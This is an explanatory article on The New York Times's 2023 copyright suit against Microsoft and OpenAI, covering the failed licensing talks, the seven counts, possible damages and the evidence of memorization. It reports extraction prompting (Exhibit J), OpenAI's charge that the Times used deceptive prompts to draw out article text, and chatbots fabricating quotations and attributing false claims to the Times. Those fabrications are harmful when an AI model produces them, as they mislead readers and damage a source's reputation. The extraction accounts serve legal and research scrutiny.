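# The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI: the copyright suit of December 2023 and its claims

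## The licensing talks and the decision to sue, April to December 2023

The New York Times filed a copyright suit, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, in the federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023. It accused Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of copying millions of its articles without permission or payment to build AI chatbots. Writers including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Jonathan Franzen and John Grisham had already sued OpenAI over their books. The Times was the first major American media organisation to sue the two companies over its written works, as Grynbaum and Mac (2023) noted in the Times's own report.

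When the three companies presented their arguments to the judge in September 2026, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) described a Times victory as a danger to the AI industry's business models. It described a defeat as a massive blow to publishers' hopes of controlling and charging for what AI companies take from their sites.

The plaintiff publishes The New York Times, the sports site The Athletic and the product-review site Wirecutter. It had nearly 10.1 million subscribers at the time and owned over 3 million registered copyrighted works, according to The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023). The defendants are Microsoft and eight linked OpenAI entities. A nonprofit founded in December 2015 heads the OpenAI entities, but for-profit companies have run most of the business since 2019. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had more than 100 million users within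 three months.

Microsoft is a defendant because it funded OpenAI, supplied its computing power and used its models in Microsoft products. By the Times's account, Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in a for-profit OpenAI company, in return for 75% of that company's profits until it recovered its money and a 49% share afterwards. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It also built a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, with 10,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), which it described as exclusively for OpenAI. Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and later renamed Copilot, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. From May 2023, a plug-in called Browse with Bing let ChatGPT draw on Microsoft's search index.

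### Models, articles and copyright

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters. According to the Times, GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion of them, though OpenAI did not disclose the model's size in its technical report. To set the parameters, a developer collects text, called a training set, runs it through the model with words hidden, and adjusts the parameters to bring the model's predictions closer to the hidden words. Developers often then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material or on people's feedback. To answer a user's question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

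OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief asking for judgment without a trial, says the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public index of billions of webpages, and from collections that OpenAI built from other websites. The company accepts that both included news articles but maintains that it wanted breadth and was not seeking news in particular. The Times alleges that the defendants gave its articles particular emphasis.

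A chatbot can reproduce an article's wording in two ways, and the difference bears on what the parties were negotiating about. The first is memorization, in which a model retains passages from its training set that the right prompt can bring out. Output that repeats such a passage word for word, or nearly so, is called regurgitation. The second is retrieval, in which the software fetches documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. The Times calls the results "synthetic search". Retrieval works on articles published the same day, so a chatbot can quote a story that was not in its training set.

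Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt, publish, perform and display it. It protects expression, meaning the particular words, but leaves facts free for anyone to use. In OpenAI's example, a newspaper that reports Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic cannot stop anyone else from passing on the news. A rival that copied the newspaper's paragraphs about it would probably need a licence or a defence.

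The defence that matters here is fair use, which in US law permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company's running web page on the case, lists as follows:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was;
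- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character, which counts towards fair use under the purpose factor.

In 2023 no US court had decided whether training a language model on other people's writing was fair use, which made a licence hard to price. If training was fair use, OpenAI owed nothing for the articles it had already copied, and any payment would be for something extra. If it was not, OpenAI faced liability for millions of works. Each side could sincerely believe in a price that the other would find absurd.

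### From the April approach to the August threat

The Times already sold licences to use its articles. A licence for a business to photocopy an article cost about ten dollars through a clearinghouse, and a licence to post one on a commercial website for up to a year cost several thousand. Large technology platforms paid royalties for narrowly defined uses. The Times let search engines index its site because they sent readers back to it. It says it had never given anyone permission to use its work for generative AI.

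The New York Times approached Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. Its complaint says the purpose was to raise intellectual property concerns and explore an amicable resolution, with commercial terms and "technological guardrails". The complaint does not define the guardrails, but they were most likely limits on how much of an article a chatbot may reproduce. The stated aims were fair value for the paper's content, a healthy news ecosystem and responsible development of the technology. This account comes from the Times's lawyers, who had good reason to make their client sound accommodating. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that after the release of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, the paper told the defendants that their tools infringed its copyrights. If this was the April contact, or part of the same exchange, the opening of the talks also served as a legal warning. Such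 a warning can later help show that infringement was wilful, for which the law allows heavier damages.

By June the Times was making its case in public. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, told an audience at the Cannes Lions advertising festival that "there must be fair value exchange for the content that's already been used", and for content that AI companies would go on using. Paying for past training is harder for an AI company to agree to, because it comes close to admitting that the training needed a licence. In a memo to staff that month about a new initiative to use AI, two senior Times managers listed "protecting our rights" among their chief worries.

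The dispute became public on 16 August, when NPR published *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl* (Allyn, 2023). Allyn reported that the Times and OpenAI had spent weeks in tense negotiations over a licence under which OpenAI would pay to incorporate Times stories in its AI tools. According to two unnamed people with direct knowledge, the discussions had become so contentious that the paper's lawyers were exploring a lawsuit. One person involved in the talks said the fear was that readers who got a paragraph-long answer based on Times reporting would have much less need to visit the Times. Allyn also quoted Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, who said that damages multiplied across millions of works could become "potentially fatal for a company".

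During the talks, the Times was closing its site to AI developers. McKay reported in *The New York Times Cracks Down on AI Scraping Its Content* that on 3 August it changed its terms of service to bar the use of its text, images, video and metadata for developing AI systems. The Times then blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI had introduced that month to collect webpages. It did this by listing GPTBot in robots.txt, a file in which a website names the crawlers it wants to keep out. Editor & Publisher used archived copies to date the block to 17 August at the latest, one day after the NPR story.

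The timing of these measures is weak evidence that the Times was already planning to sue. Jones (2023) reported in *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT* that CNN, Reuters and the Chicago Tribune had also blocked OpenAI's access. They were not all about to sue, and OpenAI itself had offered publishers the opt-out. Neither measure could undo past training. Popular Science's *The New York Times is the latest to go to battle* noted that new terms would protect content only from future models, and only if technology companies respected them. GPT-4 was already on the market, and the Times still needed an agreement or a court ruling to deal with the articles used to train it.

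### Other publishers sign, and the Times sues

OpenAI did reach terms with two large news organisations that year. In July it signed an agreement with the Associated Press for access to part of its archive. In December it made a three-year deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, for an undisclosed sum (Bergen, 2023, *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft for training their AI*). These licences show that OpenAI was willing to pay for journalism, but not that it thought the law required payment, and OpenAI has consistently maintained that it did not.

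Two days after the suit, The New York Times' *Inside the News Industry’s Uneasy Negotiations With OpenAI* (2023) reported that several other major publishers were still in talks, where agreement on price and terms "has been elusive". Washington Examiner's *News publishers negotiating with OpenAI and Microsoft for compensation* (2023), relaying that report, named News Corp, Gannett and IAC, and called the talks a collective effort. The Times itself seems unlikely to have been part of such an effort, since in August Allyn had cited reports that it would not join other media organisations in negotiating with technology companies. A person at the Times called that decision unrelated to any possible lawsuit. The industry was also wary. Andrew Morse, publisher of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, whose owner was not in talks with OpenAI, told the Times that 20 years of history had taught news organisations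 how easily they could "give away the keys to the kingdom".

OpenAI says it last communicated with the Times on 19 December. The Times sued eight days later. In its complaint, the Times covered the negotiations in a few sentences and said they had produced no resolution. A spokesperson for the Times added that the law required Microsoft and OpenAI to get permission before using the paper's work commercially, and that they had not done so. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the conversations had been "moving forward constructively" and that the company was "surprised and disappointed". Microsoft declined to comment.

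OpenAI (2024) gave the fullest account of the talks in a blog post of 8 January. It wrote that the negotiations had focused on "a high-value partnership around real-time display with attribution in ChatGPT", which would have given the Times a new way to reach readers and given ChatGPT's users access to the newspaper's reporting. OpenAI said it had also told the Times that the newspaper's content, like any single source, contributed little to existing models and would matter little to future ones. The company wrote that it learned of the lawsuit by reading The New York Times.

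OpenAI says on a later web page that the suit came "without warning", which is hard to accept as it stands. NPR had reported in August that the Times's lawyers were weighing a suit, and OpenAI had declined to comment for that story. *'New York Times' sues ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Microsoft, for copyright infringement* (2023), an NPR report published by Michigan Public on the day of the filing, says the talks had already turned acrimonious in August, with the Times threatening legal action. OpenAI may fairly claim that the date surprised it. The talks could have improved by December, and nothing the Times has published contradicts that.

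Both sides may be describing the talks honestly. OpenAI describes a retrieval deal, in which it would pay for its chatbot to fetch current articles and show them with credit. In June, Kopit Levien had also asked for payment for past use, which means training. Negotiators could have made steady progress on display but none on training, which would leave one side remembering constructive talks and the other a failure. This is an inference from public statements, since neither side has released a draft agreement. But it fits OpenAI's remark that Times content hardly mattered to its models, which is what a buyer would say when refusing to pay for training.

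OpenAI's January post also complained that the Times had mentioned seeing ChatGPT regurgitate its articles but "repeatedly refused to share any examples", although OpenAI had promised to investigate and fix any problem. As evidence of good faith, OpenAI said it had withdrawn a ChatGPT feature in July after learning that the feature could reproduce real-time content in unintended ways. If the charge is true, the Times was probably already treating its examples as evidence for a court. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) quotes a reply made the same day by the Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby. He took the post as conceding that OpenAI had used the Times's work to build ChatGPT, and denied that this was fair use "by any measure". The quoted reply does not address the charge about the examples.

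### What remains unknown about the talks

Neither side has disclosed the price it had in mind. The closest public comparison, which McKay mentioned, is the three-year, $100 million deal the Times signed with Google earlier in 2023, but that deal was to feature Times content, so it is a poor guide to the value of a training licence. The sums OpenAI paid the Associated Press and Axel Springer would be better guides, but the parties did not disclose them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever offered money for past training, what the guardrails would have been, and who let the talks lapse after 19 December. Little is known about Microsoft's part. The Times says it approached both companies, and the Washington Examiner wrote of months of confidential negotiations with both. But NPR's reports and OpenAI's post describe only the talks with OpenAI, and Microsoft has not made its own account public.

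Later court papers have not filled these gaps. The 2026 complaint repeats the original's account of the Times's April approach word for word. When the parties asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026, they redacted much of the commercial detail, including revenue comparisons, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Later that month, Bloomberg Industry Group asked the court to unseal the redacted parts of the 2026 complaint. PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026) reports that Microsoft objects to the request but the publishers do not. Unsealing those parts might reveal little about the negotiations, because they mostly concern Microsoft's role in OpenAI's alleged infringement.

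## What the complaint alleged and what it demanded

In its 69-page complaint, The New York Times alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles into training sets and that the resulting models kept copies of some of them. It also alleged that ChatGPT and Bing Chat showed users the memorized text, and that both products fetched current articles from the web and gave users long extracts. A defence to one of these four acts does not necessarily cover the others. For example, a court could hold that training is fair use and still find Microsoft liable for giving users several paragraphs of a recent article.

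### Articles in the training sets

The Times's best figures come from OpenAI's publications about its older models. To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI built a dataset called WebText from 45 million links posted by Reddit users. OpenAI published a list of WebText's top domains on GitHub, and nytimes.com is fifth, with 333,160 entries.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. In OpenAI's paper on the model, Brown and colleagues listed its training data by tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtered text from Common Crawl, the public index of webpages, supplied 410 billion. WebText2, an enlarged WebText, supplied 19 billion, and the rest came from Wikipedia and two collections of books. WebText2 held less than 4% of the tokens, but OpenAI drew 22% of the training mix from it. As a result, the model went through WebText2 about 2.9 times during training and through less than half of the Common Crawl text.

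The Times could not count its articles in either dataset directly, so it used stand-ins. OpenWebText2, an open-source re-creation of WebText2, contains 209,707 Times URLs, 1.23% of the total. For Common Crawl, the Times relied on a 2021 paper by Dodge and colleagues, who found 100 million tokens from nytimes.com in a filtered English-language subset of a 2019 snapshot. Only Wikipedia and a database of US patents supplied more, which made the Times the largest proprietary source. The Times also alleged, without citing a source, that Common Crawl as a whole holds at least 16 million unique records of its content.

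These numbers are good evidence that OpenAI copied a great many Times articles, but weaker evidence that it gave the Times "particular emphasis", as the newspaper alleged. OpenAI wrote that it sampled more often from datasets it considered higher-quality, but the extra weight applied to everything in WebText2. If the re-creation is faithful and Times pages are of average length, they made up about 0.27% of GPT-3's training mix (1.23% of a dataset with a 22% weight). That is a large share for one publisher but a very small part of the whole, so it gives some support to both sides.

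The Times had to infer what GPT-4, the model on sale when it sued, was trained on, because OpenAI did not disclose in its technical report how it had built the dataset. The newspaper cited a news report in which experts suspected that GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and a blog post claiming that 45 terabytes of text had trained GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alike. The second figure is doubtful even for GPT-3, since Brown and colleagues gave 45 terabytes as the size of their Common Crawl download before filtering and 570 gigabytes as its size afterwards. For GPT-4, the allegation that the defendants "likely" used millions of Times works in full therefore assumes that OpenAI kept using its earlier sources. The model's ability to recite Times articles supports that assumption.

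The lawsuit has since given the publishers access to internal evidence. According to PPC Land, they state in a September 2026 brief that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007. The corpus's licence allowed only non-commercial use in linguistic education, research and technology development.

### Copies inside the model

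The Times alleged that GPT-4's parameters contain retrievable copies of many articles, and that the model is therefore itself an unauthorized copy or a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one). As evidence, the newspaper attached an exhibit with examples of GPT-4 repeating long passages when prompted.

If this theory is right and a model contains copies, then Microsoft and OpenAI infringe again whenever they store or reproduce the model on Microsoft's computers, long after training has finished. A court might also order the model destroyed. In *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary* (2026), OpenAI describes training as a way "to distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world". The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can learn mostly patterns and still retain some passages word for word. A court would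 have to decide whether that retention makes the whole model a copy.

Copyright covers public display and distribution separately from copying, so showing the retained text to a user is a further act. The Times blamed OpenAI for ChatGPT's answers and Microsoft for Bing Chat's.

### How retrieval copies a current article

The Times described retrieval as the way a model uses articles published after its training data ended. The software finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model together with the question, and the model writes an answer.

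The software has to copy the article's text into the model's input before the model writes anything. Microsoft's crawler has already made another copy for the Bing index. The Times lets search engines index its site, but denies that this permission extends to supplying articles to a chatbot.

The complaint's main example of copying through retrieval is "The Secrets Hamas Knew About Israel's Military", a Times article published in October 2023. Bing Chat quoted the article at length. The text must have come through retrieval, because the training data for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, ended in April 2023. An ordinary Bing search displayed far less of the article. The chatbot's answer also lacked a prominent link to the Times's site.

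The Times gave similar examples for an article on swimming pools in Paris and for two articles that ChatGPT had fetched through Browse with Bing. In one of the Bing examples, the user named an article about the Hamptons and asked for its first paragraph, then the next. Few people looking for news would ask that way. The examples are good evidence of what the products could do in 2023, but they don't reliably indicate how often the products did it.

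The Times argued that even an answer with a link to its article draws readers away from its site, and that naming the newspaper as the source could make this worse, because users may then trust the summary without checking the article.

According to PPC Land, OpenAI later said that Bing first returns links and short snippets to Browse, and that ChatGPT then selects which pages to open. By OpenAI's count, more than 96% of the instances of infringing copying that the publishers allege against Browse involved only the snippets. If that is right, Browse retrieved full articles much less often than the complaint's examples suggest, though each retrieval could still infringe.

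### The seven counts

The Times based seven legal claims, or counts, on these allegations. The table lists what a plaintiff usually had to prove for each when the Times sued.

| Count | Defendants | What the Times had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| I. Direct copyright infringement | All | The Times owns the copyrights, and the defendant copied, distributed or displayed protected expression without permission |
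| II. Vicarious infringement | Microsoft and six OpenAI entities | Another party infringed, and the defendant could control that party's conduct and profited directly from it |
| III. Contributory infringement, through OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenAI infringed, and Microsoft knew or had reason to know of it and materially contributed |
| IV. Contributory infringement, through users | All | Users infringed, and the defendants knew or had reason to know of it and materially contributed |
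| V. Removal of copyright management information | All | The defendant intentionally removed identifying data, or distributed works knowing that it was missing, and had reason to know that this would aid or hide infringement |
| VI. Misappropriation | All | The defendant competes directly with the Times by taking a free ride on time-sensitive information that the Times gathers at a cost, and so threatens its supply |
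| VII. Trademark dilution | All | The Times's marks are famous, and the defendant's commercial use of them is likely to harm their reputation |

Direct infringement is the central claim. It requires no bad intent and covers all four acts the Times alleged. Fair use is a defence to this claim and to the vicarious and contributory claims, since nobody can be liable for assisting a lawful use.

The claims of vicarious and contributory infringement mattered most for Microsoft, which could argue that OpenAI chose the articles. The complaint alleged that Microsoft designed, operated and physically controlled the supercomputer, so it could have stopped OpenAI from training on any particular work. It also alleged that Microsoft made money by building the models into Bing Chat and other products. The vicarious count also covered the OpenAI companies that controlled the ones doing the work.

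The claim about users was a fallback in case a court decided that the person who types a prompt, not the company that runs the chatbot, makes the copy that appears on the screen. The Times argued that the defendants would still be liable because they had built and tested the models and knew what the models could reproduce.

The Times alleged that the defendants removed copyright management information, which includes titles, copyright notices and terms of use, while preparing training data and again when their products generated answers. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v Microsoft Corp* (2025), a law firm's summary of a later ruling, explains that a defendant must also know or have reasonable grounds to know that its conduct will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. The Times argued that removing the notice from an article hides its origin from users. According to PPC Land,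 OpenAI has since replied that its software was extracting readable text from web code and that any lost notices were a side effect.

The Times's claim of misappropriation, a form of unfair competition, covered commissions lost by Wirecutter, its product-review site. Wirecutter earns most of its revenue from commissions when readers follow its links to a shop and buy something. Browse with Bing correctly listed all four of Wirecutter's recommended kitchen scales and copied much of the reasoning, and Bing Chat did much the same for three cordless vacuum cleaners. A user who already has the recommendation can buy the product without using Wirecutter's link, and Wirecutter then earns nothing. The Times did not put a figure on the lost commissions. Copyright does not cover the bare fact that Wirecutter prefers a certain vacuum cleaner, which helps explain why the newspaper added the misappropriation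 claim.

The trademark claim concerned false answers that chatbots attributed to the Times or its review site, Wirecutter. Asked for the sixth paragraph of a Times article on Amazon, Bing Chat invented one, with quotations from Moira Forbes that are not in the article. It also attributed a list of 15 heart-healthy foods to a Times article that did not mention 12 of them, including red wine. A GPT model made up a Times report linking orange juice to a cancer of the lymphatic system, and GPT-4 said Wirecutter had recommended two office chairs that it had not chosen. The Times argued that such errors, known as hallucinations, damage a name that readers associate with accuracy. It added that Bing Chat would have infringed copyright if it had given the real Amazon paragraph, and that the proper response to such a request is a link.

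By June 2026, when the Times proposed a revised complaint, the misappropriation, trademark and user-based claims were gone, and the claim over copyright management information named only OpenAI.

### What "billions of dollars" could mean

The Times asked for a jury trial and said the defendants owed "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", but it did not name an exact sum.

A copyright owner can claim either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages. The Times's losses could be hard to prove. It charged businesses about ten dollars to photocopy an article, which would come to only $30 million for 3 million articles, and by its own account it had never licensed its work for generative AI, so it had no price for that use to cite. Statutory damages don't require proof of losses. Section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act normally sets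 them at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, but allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner gets one award per work from a given infringer, so training several models on the same article does not multiply the sum.

The Times claimed more than 3 million registered works in 2023. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, statutory damages for 3 million works would total $2.25 billion. The table shows how the total changes with the number of works.

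| Works counted | $750 each | $30,000 each | $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million registered works, 2023 complaint | $2.25 billion | $90 billion | $450 billion |
| 6,030,928 articles asserted by September 2026 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,400 daily issues, 1928 to 2024 | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

No court is likely to award the largest of these sums, which are simply the result of multiplication. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, which PPC Land describes as the largest publicly reported settlement over AI training.

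To reach the highest rate, the Times would have to show that the defendants knew they were infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. It pointed to the copyright notices on its webpages, its warnings, and testing that would have shown the companies what their models reproduced. It also cited a reported clash in 2023 between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Helen Toner, a board member, over a paper in which Toner had criticized the company's handling of copyright and other issues.

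The Times can recover damages for a registered work only if it includes the work in its claim and proves that the defendants copied it. In its proposed complaint of June 2026, The New York Times (2026) put its registered works at over 10 million. Its claim has grown and now covers about 6 million articles, but it may not be able to prove that all of them were copied. OpenAI says that the five groups of news publishers suing it assert more than 10.8 million works in total, but that the publishers' own experts find only 6.3 million of these in the training data.

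Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner generally cannot get statutory damages for infringement that began before it registered the work, unless it registered within three months of publication. The Times has registered its print edition every day for over 100 years, so most of what appeared in print should be eligible. Articles that ran only online, including Wirecutter's reviews, need separate registrations.

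The largest reduction in statutory damages could come from how a court counts the works infringed. Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers New York allowed one award per music album rather than one per song, because the owners had issued the songs as albums. The Times publishes its journalism both as a daily paper and as separate articles online, but it launched its news website only in 1996. According to OpenAI, two-thirds of the asserted articles date from before 1981, so they first reached readers as parts of an issue.

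If every asserted article belonged to a daily issue, the count would fall from about 6 million to about 35,400, and possible damages would shrink by a factor of roughly 170. PPC Land reports that in September 2026 the publishers asked the judge to rule that damages are calculated per article.

Section 1203 of the same law sets separate damages for the claim over copyright management information, at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. A million proven violations would therefore bring damages of at least $2.5 billion, regardless of how a court counts newspaper issues.

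### The demand to destroy models

The Times also asked for its legal costs and a permanent order against further infringement. Its most drastic request was for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works".

The demand for destruction relied on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which allows but does not require a court to order, as part of a final judgment, the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The Times would first have to win on infringement, then show that destruction is a sensible remedy when payment or a narrower order is available.

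Training sets would be easier to have erased than models, because they contain the articles as text and a developer can delete those articles without touching the models already trained on them. To have a model erased, The Times would need the court to accept that the model contains copies of its articles, or at least serves as a means of reproducing them. Developers also have no dependable way to remove every trace of specific articles from a model's parameters, so full compliance could mean training a replacement from scratch. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models, and a judge would probably weigh the disruption to them. The court seems more likely to order the companies to delete the articles from training sets, block their text in answers or pay for continued use than to order them to erase a model.

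The demand still has value as a threat, since even a small chance of losing its main products gives a company a reason to settle. The Times's proposed complaint of June 2026 repeats the demand word for word, and the wording would also cover any GPT model released after 2023 that incorporates the Times's work.

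## The evidence that the models had memorized articles, from Exhibit J to the 2026 expert studies

The New York Times's main evidence that GPT-4 had memorized its articles was Exhibit J, a 127-page attachment to the complaint containing 100 examples. For each example, The New York Times (2023) gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared the model's continuation with the rest of the article. The exhibit shows the two texts side by side, with identical wording in red.

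One example uses a 2020 article about Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Given the seven-word prompt "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included", GPT-4 continued for about 350 words, and at least the first 80 match the published article exactly. The prompt names Clearview's founder, but nobody could work out the article's wording from his name.

Another example, from a 2012 article on why Apple makes iPhones abroad, used a much longer prompt of about 240 words, which broke off mid-sentence. GPT-4 got the next few words wrong, writing "many of America's other global companies" where the article has "many of its high-technology peers". It then matched the article for more than 300 words, including employment figures and quotations.

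Other continuations start close to the original and then diverge. In an example about Asian giant hornets, GPT-4 followed the article closely for several paragraphs, then described a meeting of scientists at the point where the article describes a man finding a dead hornet by his porch. A model that predicts one word at a time can diverge from a memorized passage in this way.

The Times made Exhibit J through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send prompts to a model from their own software. The complaint also includes two examples from ChatGPT, which reproduced much less text. One concerns "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche. OpenAI (2024) counted 105 reproduced words from an article of more than 16,000, or less than 1%. The other concerns a scathing 2012 review of Guy Fieri's restaurant in Times Square. The Times asked for the opening paragraphs and then, four times, for the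 next sentence. ChatGPT gave passages from the first, second, 26th, 27th, eighth and ninth paragraphs, in that order. OpenAI accused the Times of rearranging the passages in its complaint so that they looked continuous.

A 300-word match cannot be a coincidence, so Exhibit J is strong evidence that these articles were in GPT-4's training set and that a suitable prompt could recover parts of them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI took them from the Times's own site, since OpenAI says virtually all of them also appear on several public websites. It also can't show how often users see such text, because it lists 100 successes and no failures.

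The copies on other websites may also explain why GPT-4 had memorized these articles so well. OpenAI cited a 2021 paper by Gerrit van den Burg and Christopher Williams, who found that memorization happens most often when a training set contains duplicates or near-duplicates. Widely reposted articles are therefore a poor guide to how well a model has memorized ordinary ones.

### The hacking charge

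In its blog post of 8 January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug". The Times and four other groups of publishers, now filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote the phrase in a motion.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case, writing that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results in Exhibit J. It said this person had exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and even then had to supply parts of the articles. OpenAI also complained that the Times had not disclosed its settings or whether it had used a system prompt, a standing instruction on how the model should behave.

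OpenAI also objected that the exhibit left out recent news. The articles date from 2020 or 2021, except for two older ones. The objection is weak because a training set never includes the latest news.

The Times replied in March with its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". The memorandum said the newspaper had only prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to do so because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

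The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can send a simple prompt thousands of times. The prompts in the examples above are plain extracts from articles and contain nothing deceptive, although the examples would not show a system prompt. "A few words or sentences" fits the Clearview prompt but not the iPhone one, which contains 13 complete sentences. The Times's answer to the hacking charge gives no number of attempts. OpenAI may have based its own figure on its API logs, which the publishers say it searched for the Exhibit J examples soon after the suit. If the Times made 20,000 attempts, about one in 200 produced an example for the exhibit.

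Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the matter was still open in March 2026, when OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order disclosure of the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J. OpenAI also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. The exhibit already prints the prompts that succeeded, so OpenAI presumably wanted the failed attempts and the settings.

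### What the experts measured

Experts for both sides have since measured how often the models reproduce articles, which Exhibit J does not show. Some searched real ChatGPT conversations for passages from the publishers' articles. Others prompted the models and measured how much of the articles' text they produced. The figures below, including those of the publishers' experts, come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

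| Whose expert | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim cases, or 0.00012% |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis, owner of CNET and PCMag | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting, publisher of Mother Jones | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000002% |
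| OpenAI | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen articles | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI | More than 9,400 prompts meant to extract text from 19 randomly chosen articles | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
| The Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, including some to non-public models | Partial text from under 2.6% of their articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

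OpenAI's expert found about one verbatim case in every 833,000 conversations. The passages were also short compared with those in Exhibit J, and the longest that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. But ChatGPT handles so many conversations that the total could still be large. If the sample is representative, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 such passages.

The publishers' rates cannot all refer to the same 20 million conversations, because The Intercept's rate would come to less than half a conversation in 20 million. Its expert must have searched a larger set. PPC Land reports that the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million.

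OpenAI's study of 710 articles is a useful check because the expert chose them at random and collected nearly 100 outputs for each. The prompts brought out none of the articles, but by a standard statistical rule, they could still bring out as many as 0.4% of the 10.8 million works on which the publishers are suing, or about 45,000.

The publishers' experts tried much harder to extract text and recovered some. If the 2.6% ceiling held for the Times alone, up to about 157,000 of its 6 million articles would have some recoverable text. Most of these passages were probably fragments, since 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words. But 4.4% is an average, so it could include a small number of articles that the model reproduces at length, like those the Times selected for Exhibit J.

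The publishers have said little in public about these numbers. In their motion for sanctions, they ask the judge to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, but redactions hide what their expert concluded about the sample. PPC Land reports that the publishers' September 2026 brief pursues claims over chatbot outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider the claims against OpenAI unripe until the judge rules on sanctions. The full version of their October brief is under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Readers therefore have to rely mostly on one side's summary of both sides' experiments.

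### Why the rates are so far apart

The chat-log rate is a share of conversations, whereas the 2.6% is a share of articles. Most conversations are unrelated to the news, which would keep the chat-log rate low even if the model had memorized every Times article. An article counts toward the 2.6% if any of a very large number of prompts produced part of it. A model can therefore retain passages from many thousands of articles and almost never reproduce them in conversations with users.

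People also use ChatGPT differently from experts looking for copied text. Few users want an old news article recited, and OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse such requests. The publishers' experts used API settings that the consumer version of ChatGPT does not offer. Their results are therefore better evidence than the chat logs of what the models retain, but worse evidence of what the public receives.

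OpenAI also added a filter that blocks the regurgitation of protected books and news articles. Such a filter blocks output without changing the model's parameters, so a low rate of regurgitation in filtered chats does not show that the model no longer contains memorized text. The publishers therefore wanted older conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter.

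The 108 million conversations in the expert reports appear to be these 88 million plus the original 20 million. If so, the older chats did not raise the rate, because 68 cases in 108 million is about half the rate that OpenAI's expert found in the smaller sample. The comparison is rough, since different experts may have counted different things as regurgitation, but it does not support the idea that ChatGPT reproduced news articles far more often before the filter.

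### The dispute over the chat logs

The publishers obtained the 20 million conversations after months of argument. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI was to remove names and other identifying details. It then declined to hand over the whole sample, and Judge Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

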